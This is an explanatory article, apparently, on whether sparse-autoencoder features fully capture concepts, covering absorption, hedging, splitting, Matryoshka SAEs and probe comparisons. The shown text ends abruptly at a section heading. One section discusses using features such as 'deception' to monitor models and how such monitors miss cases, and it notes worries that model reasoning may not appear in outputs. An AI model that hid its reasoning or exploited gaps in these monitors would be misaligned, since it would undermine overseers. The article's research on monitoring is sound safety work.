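# Does a sparse-autoencoder feature capture its whole concept, and can features be combined?

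## What is a sparse-autoencoder feature, and what would it mean for it to be complete or to combine?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to rewrite the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few parts chosen from a very large stock. Researchers call these parts features, and many of them seem to match something a person can name, such as a bridge, a physicist or a bug in a program. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, extracted millions of features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, including one that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images. When they set this feature to ten times its highest normal value, the model began to identify itself as the bridge.

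The way an SAE works does not imply that the feature holds everything the model represents about the bridge, or that a person could reproduce a specific feature by setting several broader ones together. "Complete" and "combine" also each cover several different claims.

A concept here is something a person names, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or "starts with S". A feature is a unit that the SAE has learned. Many papers call the unit a "latent", and some also use "feature" for the concept, which makes it easy to assume that the unit matches the concept when that is still in question.

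### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, the model produces a long list of numbers called an activation. You can picture an activation as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. Templeton and colleagues worked with activations from halfway through the model, taken from the residual stream, which is the running total to which every layer adds its output.

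Researchers usually start by assuming that concepts correspond to directions in this space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes the assumption mathematically. If two concepts are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, and their directions are w₁ and w₂, the activation contains x₁w₁ + x₂w₂. Older evidence for this includes word arithmetic, in which the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Another argument is that each layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums of its input, so it can pick out, in a single step, a concept stored as a direction.

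Chris Olah, a co-author of the paper, later wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that this definition had combined two claims. The first is that every concept occupies a single dimension. The second is that representations add, so when concepts occur together their vectors are summed, and when a concept is more strongly present its vector is longer. Concepts that each span several dimensions could still add in this way. Olah thinks addition is the more fundamental property, and that most interpretability work could do without the claim that each concept has a single dimension.

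A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other. If the directions need only be nearly at right angles, the number that fit grows exponentially with n. Superposition is the use of this extra room to store more concepts than there are dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five inputs in two dimensions. When the inputs were active most of the time, the network stored only the two most important, each in its own direction. When each input was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

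The drawback is interference. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so an input of strength 1 along one direction also registers as 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) along each neighbour, even though neither neighbour is present. The network can filter out some of this noise, and it can tolerate the rest because rare inputs seldom occur together.

Researchers dispute how much of this carries over to real language models. Part of the case for superposition was that many neurons, the individual units inside a network's layers, seemed to respond to unrelated things. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) attributed this to ordinary and mostly fixable causes instead, and estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job, where a pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activity. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for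 Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. On the other side, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured 23 open models and found that larger ones need more neurons per token to keep their predictions nearly intact, with the largest Gemma 3 model needing about twenty times as many as the smallest.

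This dispute leaves open whether the residual stream holds more concepts than dimensions. As *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out, a neuron can mix meanings without superposition, for instance when concepts are at right angles to each other but not aligned with individual neurons. To a first approximation, the residual stream has no preferred axes, so finding concepts in it requires searching for directions.

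### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

An SAE does the searching without labels. Write a for the activation. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, turns it into a list z with one value per feature:

z = ReLU(W_enc a + b_enc)

ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero; later designs use other nonlinearities in its place. Each row of the matrix W_enc is one feature's encoder direction. The more closely the activation lines up with it, the higher the feature's value, and below a learned threshold the value is exactly zero. When the value is above zero, the feature "fires". The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from the list:

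â = W_dec z + b_dec = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Here dᵢ, a column of W_dec, is the decoder direction of feature i, meaning what the feature adds to the activation when it fires. The encoder and decoder directions of a feature can differ, so the pattern that detects a concept need not be the pattern that writes it. Whatever the sum misses, a − â, is the reconstruction error. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise the average of

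‖a − â‖² + λ Σ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖

over a large body of text. The term on the left penalises reconstruction error. The term on the right penalises activity, and so pushes most feature values to zero; the constant λ sets the balance. The factor ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the decoder direction, closes a loophole: without it, the SAE could shrink every value and lengthen every direction to match, and escape the penalty for free.

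Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features fired on each token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The features therefore left up to 35% of the variance unexplained, as reconstruction error.

Sparse autoencoders are trained to reconstruct activations with a low sparsity penalty. Features that match concepts are a by-product of this objective, which can also favour features that don't match individual concepts. Suppose two concepts have perpendicular directions of length 1 and both are present at strength 1. Two separate features incur a penalty of 2λ. One fused feature that points halfway between them reconstructs the same activation with a value of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. If the two concepts occur together often enough, training favours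 a dedicated feature for the combination. The general features may then stop activating when both concepts are present, an effect known as absorption.

### Where the names come from

An SAE produces numbered features, which people or other models then name. The standard method is to collect the texts on which a feature fires most strongly and describe what they share; Templeton and colleagues showed examples from the top 20. To check four of their names, they had Claude 3 Opus grade roughly 1,000 activations of each feature on a scale from 0 (the description is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (it cleanly identifies the text). Strong activations scored high, and weaker ones scored lower. The Golden Gate Bridge feature also fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks.

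The blog post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objected that this makes the name misleading. By the grader's scores, the text at the feature's median activation is irrelevant to the bridge, and the name fits fewer than 10% of activations, a figure estimated by eye from a published graph. Templeton and colleagues' partial answer is that the largest activations have the most influence on what the model does. Both points can be right, because the name describes the feature's strongest activations, while a monitor that counts every non-zero value also includes weaker ones that the name doesn't fit.

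High scores on this test show specificity, the likelihood that the concept is present when the feature fires. Anthropic distinguishes this from sensitivity, the likelihood that the feature fires when the concept is present. Reading the texts that activate a feature most strongly cannot reveal poor sensitivity, because they exclude texts that contain the concept but don't activate the feature.

### Changing features and reading concepts

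To test what a feature does, researchers clamp it: they fix its value by hand while the model runs. Suppose a feature has the value 0.5 on some token and a researcher clamps it to 10. The SAE's reconstruction changes by 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 times the feature's decoder direction. Templeton and colleagues then added the original reconstruction error back, unaltered, so the model continues from

a′ = a + 9.5dᵢ

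Clamping a feature leaves every other feature's value unchanged, along with the error, which is the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Ablating a feature means clamping it to zero, which in this example subtracts 0.5dᵢ. This removes only that feature's contribution to the reconstruction, so any trace of the concept in other features or in the error remains.

Papers often give clamping strengths as multiples of the highest value the feature reached on a large sample of text. Templeton and colleagues typically tried values from −10 to 10 on that scale. They usually had to go outside the feature's normal range to get interesting results, but extreme values around 100 made the model produce nonsense. They suspected that they needed such large values because they changed one feature at a time, whereas several related features are active together in ordinary text.

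Clamping is one form of steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. Another way to get a direction is to take the average activation on texts that show a concept and subtract the average on texts that do not. Templeton and colleagues built such vectors from one or two examples of each kind for seven concepts that their features could already steer. The vectors worked about as well as the features for two concepts and failed for the other five. They noted that this simpler method might do as well as features, or better, with more examples.

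The main alternative to a feature for detecting a concept in an activation is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples. It computes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers and classifies the concept as present if the sum passes a threshold. Unlike an SAE, a probe requires someone to choose the concept in advance. But it can use the whole activation, including the part the SAE fails to reconstruct, so comparing a feature with a probe can show what the feature misses.

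### Four senses of "complete"

The statement that a feature fully encodes its concept can mean any of the following.

- Coverage: the feature fires whenever the concept is present. This is perfect sensitivity, and it depends on the encoder.
- Information: the feature's value carries everything about the concept that anyone could read from the activation. To test this, one compares a probe that sees only zᵢ with a probe that sees all of a.
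- Dimension: one direction suffices for the concept's internal structure. Olah's example of how this could fail is the days of the week. If a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, the days may form a continuous path, and a single arrow that can only grow or shrink cannot trace it.
- Control: clamping the feature to a high value adds the whole concept to the model's behaviour, and ablating the feature removes the whole concept.

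A feature can satisfy one of these criteria and fail another. Clamping sets a feature's activation directly, overriding the encoder, so the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration would have come out the same even if the feature had missed half of all ordinary mentions of the bridge. The demonstration also doesn't show that removing the feature would remove the model's knowledge of the bridge. Redundancy can separate information from control, because when two features each carry the full signal, either one is a perfect readout, but ablating only one may change nothing.

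### Three senses of "combine"

Templeton and colleagues listed the five features that fired most strongly on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge". The strongest was the feature for that particular bridge, followed by features for the word "bridge" in many languages, for phrases with "Golden Gate", for "Bridge" in the names of specific bridges, and for famous landmarks. The specific feature and several broader ones were active at once, and they could be related in three ways.

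- Directions add up: the decoder direction of the specific feature is close to a weighted sum of the broader ones, say d(Golden Gate Bridge) ≈ α·d(bridge) + β·d(San Francisco). This concerns the fixed dictionary, and one can check it without running the model.
- Parts switch on: a phrase activates the features of its parts. This concerns what the encoder does with a given text.
- Effects add: clamping several features changes behaviour by the sum of what each does alone. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes that two features separately cause in some output, such as the log-probability of a word, and Δ₁₂ is the change from clamping both, then additivity means Δ₁₂ = Δ₁ + Δ₂.

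One of these can also hold without another. The fused feature in the penalty calculation above is an exact sum of two directions, yet the lowest-penalty encoding of the pair leaves both general features off. Clamping two features adds a multiple of d₁ and a multiple of d₂, so their effects add by construction at the layer where the clamping happens. The layers above are nonlinear and can amplify the pair or cancel it.

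### Why the answers matter

Interest in reading activations directly has grown as models have become more capable. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's researchers worry about relying on a model's outputs and written reasoning, because more of its thinking may happen without appearing in them. Monitoring a feature named "deception" seems like an obvious alternative. Templeton and colleagues hoped to detect deception reliably, but said their work did not show that any feature was useful for safety.

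Such a monitor can miss cases if its feature doesn't cover the whole concept, and it can raise false alarms if its threshold is low. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a hypothetical operator who shuts a system down whenever its "code error" feature fires too much. The feature also fires on many things that are not errors, but raising the threshold to exclude them would let some real errors through.

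Someone who ablates a feature for biological weapons depends on control, specifically on ablation removing the concept. Clamping a feature upwards doesn't test this, however striking the result. Combination matters most where a concept has no dedicated feature. Even the SAE with 34 million features lacked one for many things that Claude 3 Sonnet could discuss. Templeton and colleagues suggested that related features might together represent such concepts, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" pick out New York City. If features combine only for reading, an operator could watch for that pair but could not count on clamping both to produce the concept of New York City.

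## Does a feature fire every time its concept is present?

A feature often fails to fire on some cases of its concept. When researchers compare features with labelled examples, they find features that fire on most cases of a concept but not all, even when the concept is as simple as the first letter of a word.

Most of these studies score a feature as a classifier. They use "recall" for sensitivity, the share of the concept's cases that the feature catches, and "precision" for specificity, the share of the feature's firings that are correct. The F1 score combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), and equals 1 only when both are perfect.

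### How absorption makes a hole

The best-understood cause of such gaps is feature absorption, which *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) identified and named. It arises when a specific concept, the child, implies a more general one, the parent. For example, the word "short" is a child of the concept "starts with S".

Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. In this simplified picture, an ordinary S word produces the activation p, and "short" produces p + c. An SAE with two features can reconstruct both activations exactly in two ways.

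In the tidy solution, one feature writes p, the other writes c, and both fire on "short". In the absorbed solution, one feature still writes p but fires only on the other S words, while the second writes (p + c)/√2 and fires alone on "short". This second feature is the fused feature from the earlier penalty calculation, so the penalty on "short" is about 1.41λ instead of 2λ. The penalty on other S words is λ either way. The SAE doesn't need a separate feature for c because "short" never occurs without its first letter. It still needs a feature for p because other S words contain p without c, but that feature no longer fires on "short".

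The encoder causes the feature to miss "short". With encoder direction p, the feature would respond to "short" with p · (p + c) = 1. If the encoder direction is p − c instead, the response to other S words is still (p − c) · p = 1, but the response to "short" is (p − c) · (p + c) = 1 − 1 = 0. The decoder direction is still exactly p, so anyone who inspects only the decoder will see a perfect "starts with S" feature.

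Chanin and colleagues proved that training can reach this state gradually. In their proof, δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption), the parent feature's encoder direction is p − δc, and the child feature's decoder direction is c + δp. On "short", the parent feature has the value 1 − δ and the child feature has the value 1, so the reconstruction is (1 − δ)p + c + δp = p + c for every δ. Their penalty is the sum of the features' values, which falls steadily from 2 to 1 as δ rises. If each value is also multiplied by the length of its decoder direction, the penalty becomes (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which falls from 2 to √2. Since the reconstruction stays the same, each small step towards absorption lowers the loss under either penalty.

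They also trained SAEs with four features on artificial data built from four known concepts, whose directions were perpendicular in a 50-dimensional space. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. Then they let one concept (the child), present in 5% of the data, occur only alongside another (the parent), present in 25%. The parent's feature stopped firing whenever the child was present, and the child's feature came to include the parent's direction. The other two concepts were unaffected. At these frequencies, full absorption reduces the average sparsity penalty for the pair from 0.30λ to about 0.27λ without making the reconstruction less accurate.

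Real concepts vary in strength and seldom imply each other perfectly. Under those conditions, the parent's feature sometimes fired weakly, rather than not at all, in joint cases, where parent and child occurred together. When the parent's strength varied slightly, its feature fired at 0.22 on a joint case with parent strength 1.00, at 0.12 with strength 0.90, and not at all with strength 0.75. When the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, the parent's feature fired at 0.67 on joint cases instead of 1. A monitor with a threshold above those values would miss such cases even though the feature is active.

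Absorption also appeared in a variant of the TopK SAE, a design that keeps only the strongest features instead of penalising activity. Absorption helps indirectly there, because using one fewer feature on "short" leaves room for another that reduces the reconstruction error.

Absorption depends on a difference between the encoder and the decoder, so an obvious fix is to tie them, making each feature detect and write the same direction. This prevents absorption in toy models. But when concepts have to share dimensions, a tied SAE can no longer reconstruct the activations exactly, although with ten concepts in nine dimensions it still finds the right directions. Success with ten concepts is also weak evidence that tying would work in an SAE with thousands of features.

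### The first-letter experiments

To look for absorption in a language model, Chanin and colleagues needed a concept with an indisputable right answer that the model could give, so they chose the first letters of words. They mainly studied Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, using SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features from Gemma Scope, a public collection trained on that model. Each prompt gave solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and ended with a new word whose first letter the model had to supply.

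They took the activation at the new word and trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the words, keeping the rest for testing. Then, for each letter, they picked the feature whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's direction. Usually one feature, or at most a couple, stood out.

No SAE matched the probes. The kind of error depended on L0, the average number of features that fire on a token. Letter features had high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and low precision and high recall in SAEs with a high L0. Average F1 was best at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second half, but rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0, so no single L0 suits every concept in the same SAE.

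Feature 6510, in an SAE on layer 3, works as a "starts with S" detector with an F1 of 0.81. In a list of S words, it fired on every one except "short", where feature 1085 fired instead. Feature 1085 responds to variants of "short", such as "SHORT", and anyone naming it from its top examples would call it "short".

Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of feature 6510's similarity. But it fires about five times as strongly on "short" as feature 6510 does on other S words, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the activation.

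Chanin and colleagues used an ablation to test whether the model uses this contribution. They measured the model's raw score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25. Setting feature 1085 to zero lowered this difference by more than 6, while no other feature had an effect as large as 0.5. That alone could mean that the model needs the information that the word is "short" to spell it. So they removed the part of feature 1085's direction that lies along the probe direction and ablated what was left. The effect disappeared, so the small "starts with S" component had carried the information that the model used.

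For this token, then, the SAE still represents the concept, but with a different feature. Ablating feature 6510 here would do nothing, because its value is already zero. A related experiment zeroed the feature for a word's true first letter and raised the feature for another letter to its usual value. In the best SAEs, on layers 7 to 9, this often changed the model's answer, but the effect varied widely around the average, from a complete switch for some words to no change for others. Absorption would produce this variation, though the experiment did not isolate it as the cause.

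### Splitting does less damage

Absorption is easy to confuse with feature splitting, in which several narrower features divide a concept between them. In one of the Gemma Scope SAEs, feature 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and feature 7657 on tokens that start with a capital "L". Together they cover the letter, and their names make both easy to find.

Chanin and colleagues detected splits by training probes on a limited number of features and counting a split whenever an added feature raised F1 by more than 0.03. For the letter L, a second feature raised F1 by about 0.08, and each further feature added less than 0.01. For N, no added feature helped that much. This method doesn't detect absorbed cases, because each absorbing feature covers only one word or a few. Completing the "starts with S" feature by hand would require finding "short" and every similar exception.

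Splitting can still remove a useful general feature. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of a "punctuation mark" feature that splits into features for commas, periods and question marks. Together these cover every case, but no feature then represents punctuation in general, which may be the concept the model itself uses.

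### How often absorption happens

Chanin and colleagues counted a word as absorbed only if no feature for its letter fired, the probe still classified the letter correctly, and one other feature, partly aligned with the probe, had by far the largest ablation effect. This count is conservative because it leaves out words on which the letter's feature fires weakly and words on which several features share the absorbed content. They also stopped at layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because after that the model has already moved the letter information to the end of the prompt, so ablations at the word itself have little effect.

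Even so, they found absorption in every SAE they tested, including ones they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in SAEs with more features or a lower L0.

In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) repeated the task on 36 other SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, using a similar criterion that requires no ablation. In TopK SAEs with 65,000 features and an L0 of 20 to 40, 22% to 32% of the words the probe got right were absorbed cases. In TopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 or more, the rate was at most 2.4%. In ReLU SAEs, which use the kind of penalty described earlier, it was at most 7.8%.

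Features can miss much of their concept even when the absorption rate is low. In the ReLU SAEs with an L0 below about 50, the letter features fired on only 9–70% of the relevant words, and no other feature absorbed the ones they missed. Across SAEs, the absorption rate was almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.15) to the total share of misses, which matters more to anyone building a monitor.

Letting more features fire does reduce absorption, but it makes the letter features less specific. Zhang and colleagues measured both effects in TopK SAEs with 65,000 features:

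| L0 | How often the letter's feature fires when a narrower one does | Precision of the letter's feature | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 41% | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| 160 | 91% | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| 640 | 99% | 0.16 | 0.19 |

At an L0 of 640, the main feature for a letter fired on at least half of the words for each of about nine letters on average. It now missed hardly any of the words for its own letter, but it was no longer specific to that letter.

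Their measurements also complicate the toy explanation of why the parent's feature doesn't fire. A TopK feature can respond to a token and still have a value of zero, because stronger features take all the available places. With 20 places, the letter's feature had a positive response on 85–96% of the tokens where only a narrower feature fired, compared with 2–12% for a random feature. But it usually ranked far below the cutoff, with a median rank between 500 and 2,900 when there were 80 or more places. The encoder directions of the parent and child features were nearly at right angles, whereas in the toy solution the parent's encoder direction points partly away from the child's. Competition for places seems to explain more of the parent's failures to fire in these SAEs than the toy solution's subtraction does.

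*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) audited several standard measures but excluded absorption, on the grounds that it diagnoses one failure and does not measure general quality, so the audit does not establish how far to trust these absorption rates. A second count by Zhang and colleagues gives some reason to trust them. It identified absorbed words using only labels and firings, and across TopK SAEs it correlated at 0.975 with the count based on probes. Most of the evidence concerns spelling, although *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test from letters to families of concepts.

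### When the name is wrong

Whether a feature has missed an example depends on which concept a person had in mind. Zhang and colleagues make this explicit by treating a concept as the set of data points it applies to, and a feature as the set of data points on which it fires. A feature covers a concept if the feature's set contains the concept's set, and a name is good if the two sets are nearly the same.

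For each letter in each SAE, they found the most selective feature that fired on at least 70% of the letter's tokens. Only 5% of these features closely matched the letter. Most often, the feature fired on nearly all of the letter's tokens, but on 2.7 times as many tokens in total. Many of the extra tokens had the letter in second place or soon after the start of a word inside the token. For example, the feature for B also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". Something like "B near the start" would be a better name for it, though no simple description fitted these features well.

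Some holes similarly occur because the model's activation barely contains the concept, so the SAE cannot recover it. The tokens that these broad features missed were mostly non-English, such as Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber-", and no other feature had absorbed them. A probe recognised the first letter on only 36% of the missed tokens, compared with 97% of those the features detected.

When absorption occurred, it rarely followed the parent-and-child pattern. About half of the tokens that activated an absorbing feature did not start with the relevant letter. In one SAE with about 4,000 features, the S feature missed 682 tokens, and 306 of them activated a feature for the fragment "st", which also fired on "estanding". Elsewhere, the absorbed tokens were spread across features for words or stems, often together with their translations. Each feature accounted for about 1% of the misses,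 and together they accounted for 50–71%. Repairing a letter feature by adding its absorbing features would therefore require many of them, and most also fire on other things.

### Hedging: when an SAE has too few features

Absorption can occur only if the SAE has enough latents to represent both the general feature and the specific one. With too few, a different distortion appears. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) attributes it to the reconstruction error rather than the sparsity penalty.

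Suppose an SAE has only one feature for p and c, and c is present in 20% of the cases where p is, and never without p. If the feature's output is p alone, the squared error is 1 whenever c is present, or 0.20 on average. If the output is always p + 0.2c, the squared error is 0.04 in 80% of cases and 0.64 in the other 20%. This averages 0.16, so the mixture has a lower average error even though it is never exactly right. In a toy experiment with these frequencies, the SAE's single feature contained about a quarter as much c as p. Raising the sparsity penalty did not help, because the mixture doesn't make the feature fire more often.

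Hedging requires only that two concepts be correlated. If they tend to occur together, the feature for one includes some of the other, although a strong sparsity penalty can prevent this. If they tend not to occur together, the feature includes a negative amount of the other, whatever the penalty. When the concepts were independent, the feature included none of the other.

A hedged feature can still fire when its concept is present, but its value depends partly on another concept that its name doesn't mention, which makes any threshold less reliable. Tying the encoder and decoder weights doesn't help, because hedging alters both in the same way. In an analysis of a tied SAE with one feature, the loss was lowest when the feature mixed the two concepts.

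Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in language-model SAEs by adding 64 new features to a trained SAE, then continuing to train both it and a copy without the additions. If an old feature had contained part of a concept that now had its own feature, the old feature's decoder direction should shift along the new one's. Absorption could not explain this shift, because it leaves the parent's decoder direction unchanged. In Gemma-2-2B, the shift was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer than in bigger ones. It shrank as SAEs grew but did not reach zero even with 65,536 features.

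The two problems therefore pull in opposite directions. A larger SAE hedges less and absorbs more, so changing its size cannot remove both.

### Matryoshka SAEs and distillation

The best-known attempt to avoid this trade-off is the Matryoshka SAE of Bussmann and colleagues, named after Russian nesting dolls. It trains one dictionary so that its first few features must reconstruct the activation on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all the groups:

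Σₘ ‖a − âₘ‖²

Here âₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features. The early features tend to become general, because a small number of them must reconstruct as much of the activation as possible.

Suppose, in the "short" example, that a small group contains the "starts with S" feature but not the "short" feature. If the "starts with S" feature fires, the group's squared error on "short" is ‖c‖² = 1. If it doesn't fire, the error is ‖p + c‖² = 2, so the hole that improved sparsity now makes the group's reconstruction less accurate.

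In a toy model with a tree of parent and child concepts, an ordinary SAE's parent features failed to fire on some instances of their concepts, while a Matryoshka SAE's parent features stayed active. Bussmann and colleagues also studied a small model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary SAE with 300 features, one fired on female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature. On Gemma-2-2B, with 40 features active per token, Matryoshka SAEs showed much less absorption than ordinary ones but slightly worse reconstruction.

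The repair reintroduces hedging, because the small inner groups are in effect narrow SAEs. A group that contains the parent feature but not the child can reduce its error by outputting p + 0.2c, as in the calculation above. In their work on hedging, Chanin and colleagues found that changing the relative weight of the groups gives a better balance between the two problems, but both remain.

In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) try to improve on this by keeping features that repeatedly prove useful. They train a Matryoshka SAE, estimate how much each general feature affects the language model's prediction of the next token, and keep the smallest set that accounts for 90% of the total effect. They then freeze the encoder directions of that set and retrain everything else from scratch. After seven rounds on Gemma-2-2B, 197 features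 had survived the last two selections.

New SAEs built around these 197 features scored better on absorption than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs. Finding the set took seven training runs. In the sparsest SAEs, an automated measure of how well the features can be explained dropped sharply. The 197 features were also exempt from the sparsity limit. This exemption could reduce absorption by itself, but SAEs without it showed similar trends. Freezing the encoder directions leaves the features' thresholds free to change, so a feature's coverage can still differ from one training run to the next.

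### Holes in images

In image models, it can be possible to see where a feature fails to fire on part of its concept. Models such as DINOv2 divide an image into small patches and compute an activation for each, so researchers can map where a feature fires. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, show maps in which a feature for grass or a staircase fires on scattered pieces of it, while different features fire on neighbouring patches.

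They trace part of this to an assumption in the training objective. An ordinary SAE treats every patch separately, so shuffling an image's patches wouldn't change the loss. Training therefore doesn't favour a feature that covers a whole region over one that covers scattered fragments. But neighbouring patches tend to contain the same things, and DINOv2's activations reflect this.

Spatial-SAE predicts a shared part of each patch's features from neighbouring patches and models the rest locally. Its loss penalises differences in the shared part between neighbouring patches. The evaluation score is the F1 of the best feature for each labelled class, as a percentage of a linear probe's F1. For TopK SAEs, this score rose from 57.5% to 65.4%, and a measure of how consistently features respect region boundaries rose from 15.5 to 25.9. Three other SAE designs also improved.

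All of them reconstructed the activations less accurately. For TopK SAEs, explained variance fell by 0.11 for broad patterns and by 0.37 for fine detail, so the method is a poor choice where small details matter. The best single features still reach only 65% of a probe's score.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, tested features against human labels for bird attributes in one image collection and everyday objects in another. They also used an image generator to make pairs of images that differ in one respect, such as a bird whose plain breast becomes spotted or a scene with its umbrella removed. A feature that tracks an attribute should switch on or off when the edit adds or removes that attribute.

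The two tests sometimes disagreed. For TopK SAEs on the bird images, the match with human labels improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 features, while the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. The larger dictionaries had features that fired on the right photographs without tracking the attribute itself, perhaps because they responded to something that usually appears with it. Matryoshka SAEs did not solve this. On the edited everyday scenes, they kept improving up to 2,048 features but scored lower overall than the other designs.

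Klotz and colleagues also allowed a group of up to three features to stand for one label, counting the label as present if any of them fired. They built each group one feature at a time, adding whichever feature best covered the images the group still missed. Groups consistently matched the labels better than single features did, as one would expect if SAEs divide concepts among several features. But on the bird images, even the groups scored well below a linear probe that could use the whole activation.

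## How much does the model know about a concept that its feature leaves out?

A single feature usually captures only part of the information about a concept that a classifier can extract from the same activation. The rest tends to be mostly in other features and partly in the reconstruction error. Some concepts that a model has clearly learned have no feature. It is harder to establish whether the model uses all the information that a classifier can extract.

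### Locating the missing information

Researchers can locate the missing information by training probes on the same labelled examples but with different inputs: one feature's value, the values of the k most relevant features, the SAE's full reconstruction, or the raw activation.

| If a probe on … | does better than a probe on … | information about the concept lies in … |
|---|---|---|
| k features | one feature | a few other features |
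| the full reconstruction | k features | many more features |
| the raw activation | the full reconstruction | the reconstruction error |

A linear probe gives each activation a score w · a, where w is the probe's direction. Write e for the reconstruction error, so that a = â + e. Then

w · a = w · b_dec + Σ zᵢ(w · dᵢ) + w · e

The score is therefore a weighted sum of all the feature values, plus a constant and a contribution from the error. A probe on one feature uses only one of the feature terms.

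The encoder computes the features from the activation, so they cannot contain information that the activation lacks. They can make the activation's information easier to read, because the encoder applies a threshold, a nonlinear step that a linear probe cannot perform. A probe on the features can therefore sometimes beat a linear probe on the raw activation.

Some of these studies report accuracy, the share of examples that a probe classifies correctly. Others report AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. If a feature fires on 60% of positive examples and no negative ones, the other 40% of positives tie with the negatives, so its AUC is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

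### One feature against many

In the broadest comparison, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, ranging from spotting the phrase "living room" to judging whether a headline made the front page. They mainly used Gemma-2-9B, a larger relative of the model in the first-letter experiments, and read its activation at the last token of each text. For each task, they ranked the features by how much their average values differed between positive and negative examples, then trained probes on the top k.

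On almost every dataset, the AUC kept rising as k grew towards 512, usually gradually. One feature was nearly enough for some concepts and far from enough for others, as these examples from an SAE with about 131,000 features show:

| Task | AUC of the best single feature | What the feature responds to, according to a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "living room" | 0.999 | rooms in a house, particularly living rooms |
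| Place is in Italy | 0.989 | names of researchers and scientific authors |
| Athlete plays basketball | 0.943 | basketball teams, players and terms |
| Historical figure is male | 0.892 | references to women |
| Text is by ChatGPT, not a person | 0.816 | statistical or numerical data |
| Question is about someone's beliefs | 0.638 | status or condition in technical or medical texts |

A high score doesn't prove that the feature represents the concept. The feature that picked out ChatGPT's writing fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation, and in that dataset ChatGPT's texts were more likely to end with a full stop. Another feature separated news topics with an AUC of about 0.99, apparently by responding to the length of the text.

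A correctly named feature can still cover only one form of its concept. The "living room" feature's AUC fell to 0.64 when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test sentences into French. They then tried the phrase in 15 other languages. The feature fired most strongly on the English version and not at all on the French one.

Kantamneni and colleagues mainly tested whether SAE features would help someone who already had ordinary classifiers. For each task, they used validation data to choose the best of five standard methods, then chose again with probes on 16 or 128 features among the options. They selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. SAE probes beat the standard methods on only 2.2% of datasets. They also gave no average advantage when examples were few, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong. The main results were similar on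 Llama-3.1-8B.

Taking each feature's highest value across the whole text raised the SAE probes' win rate to 19.6%, but the standard probes still used only the last token. Against a baseline that also used every token, the win rate fell to 8.7%.

These comparisons show that small groups of features leave out information, but not whether that information is in the other features or in the reconstruction error. A probe on 128 features lacks both, so either could explain why a probe on the raw activation does better. Newer SAE designs did not clearly help, since the slight improvement across eight of them was much smaller than the variation between datasets.

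### Larger dictionaries can scatter a concept

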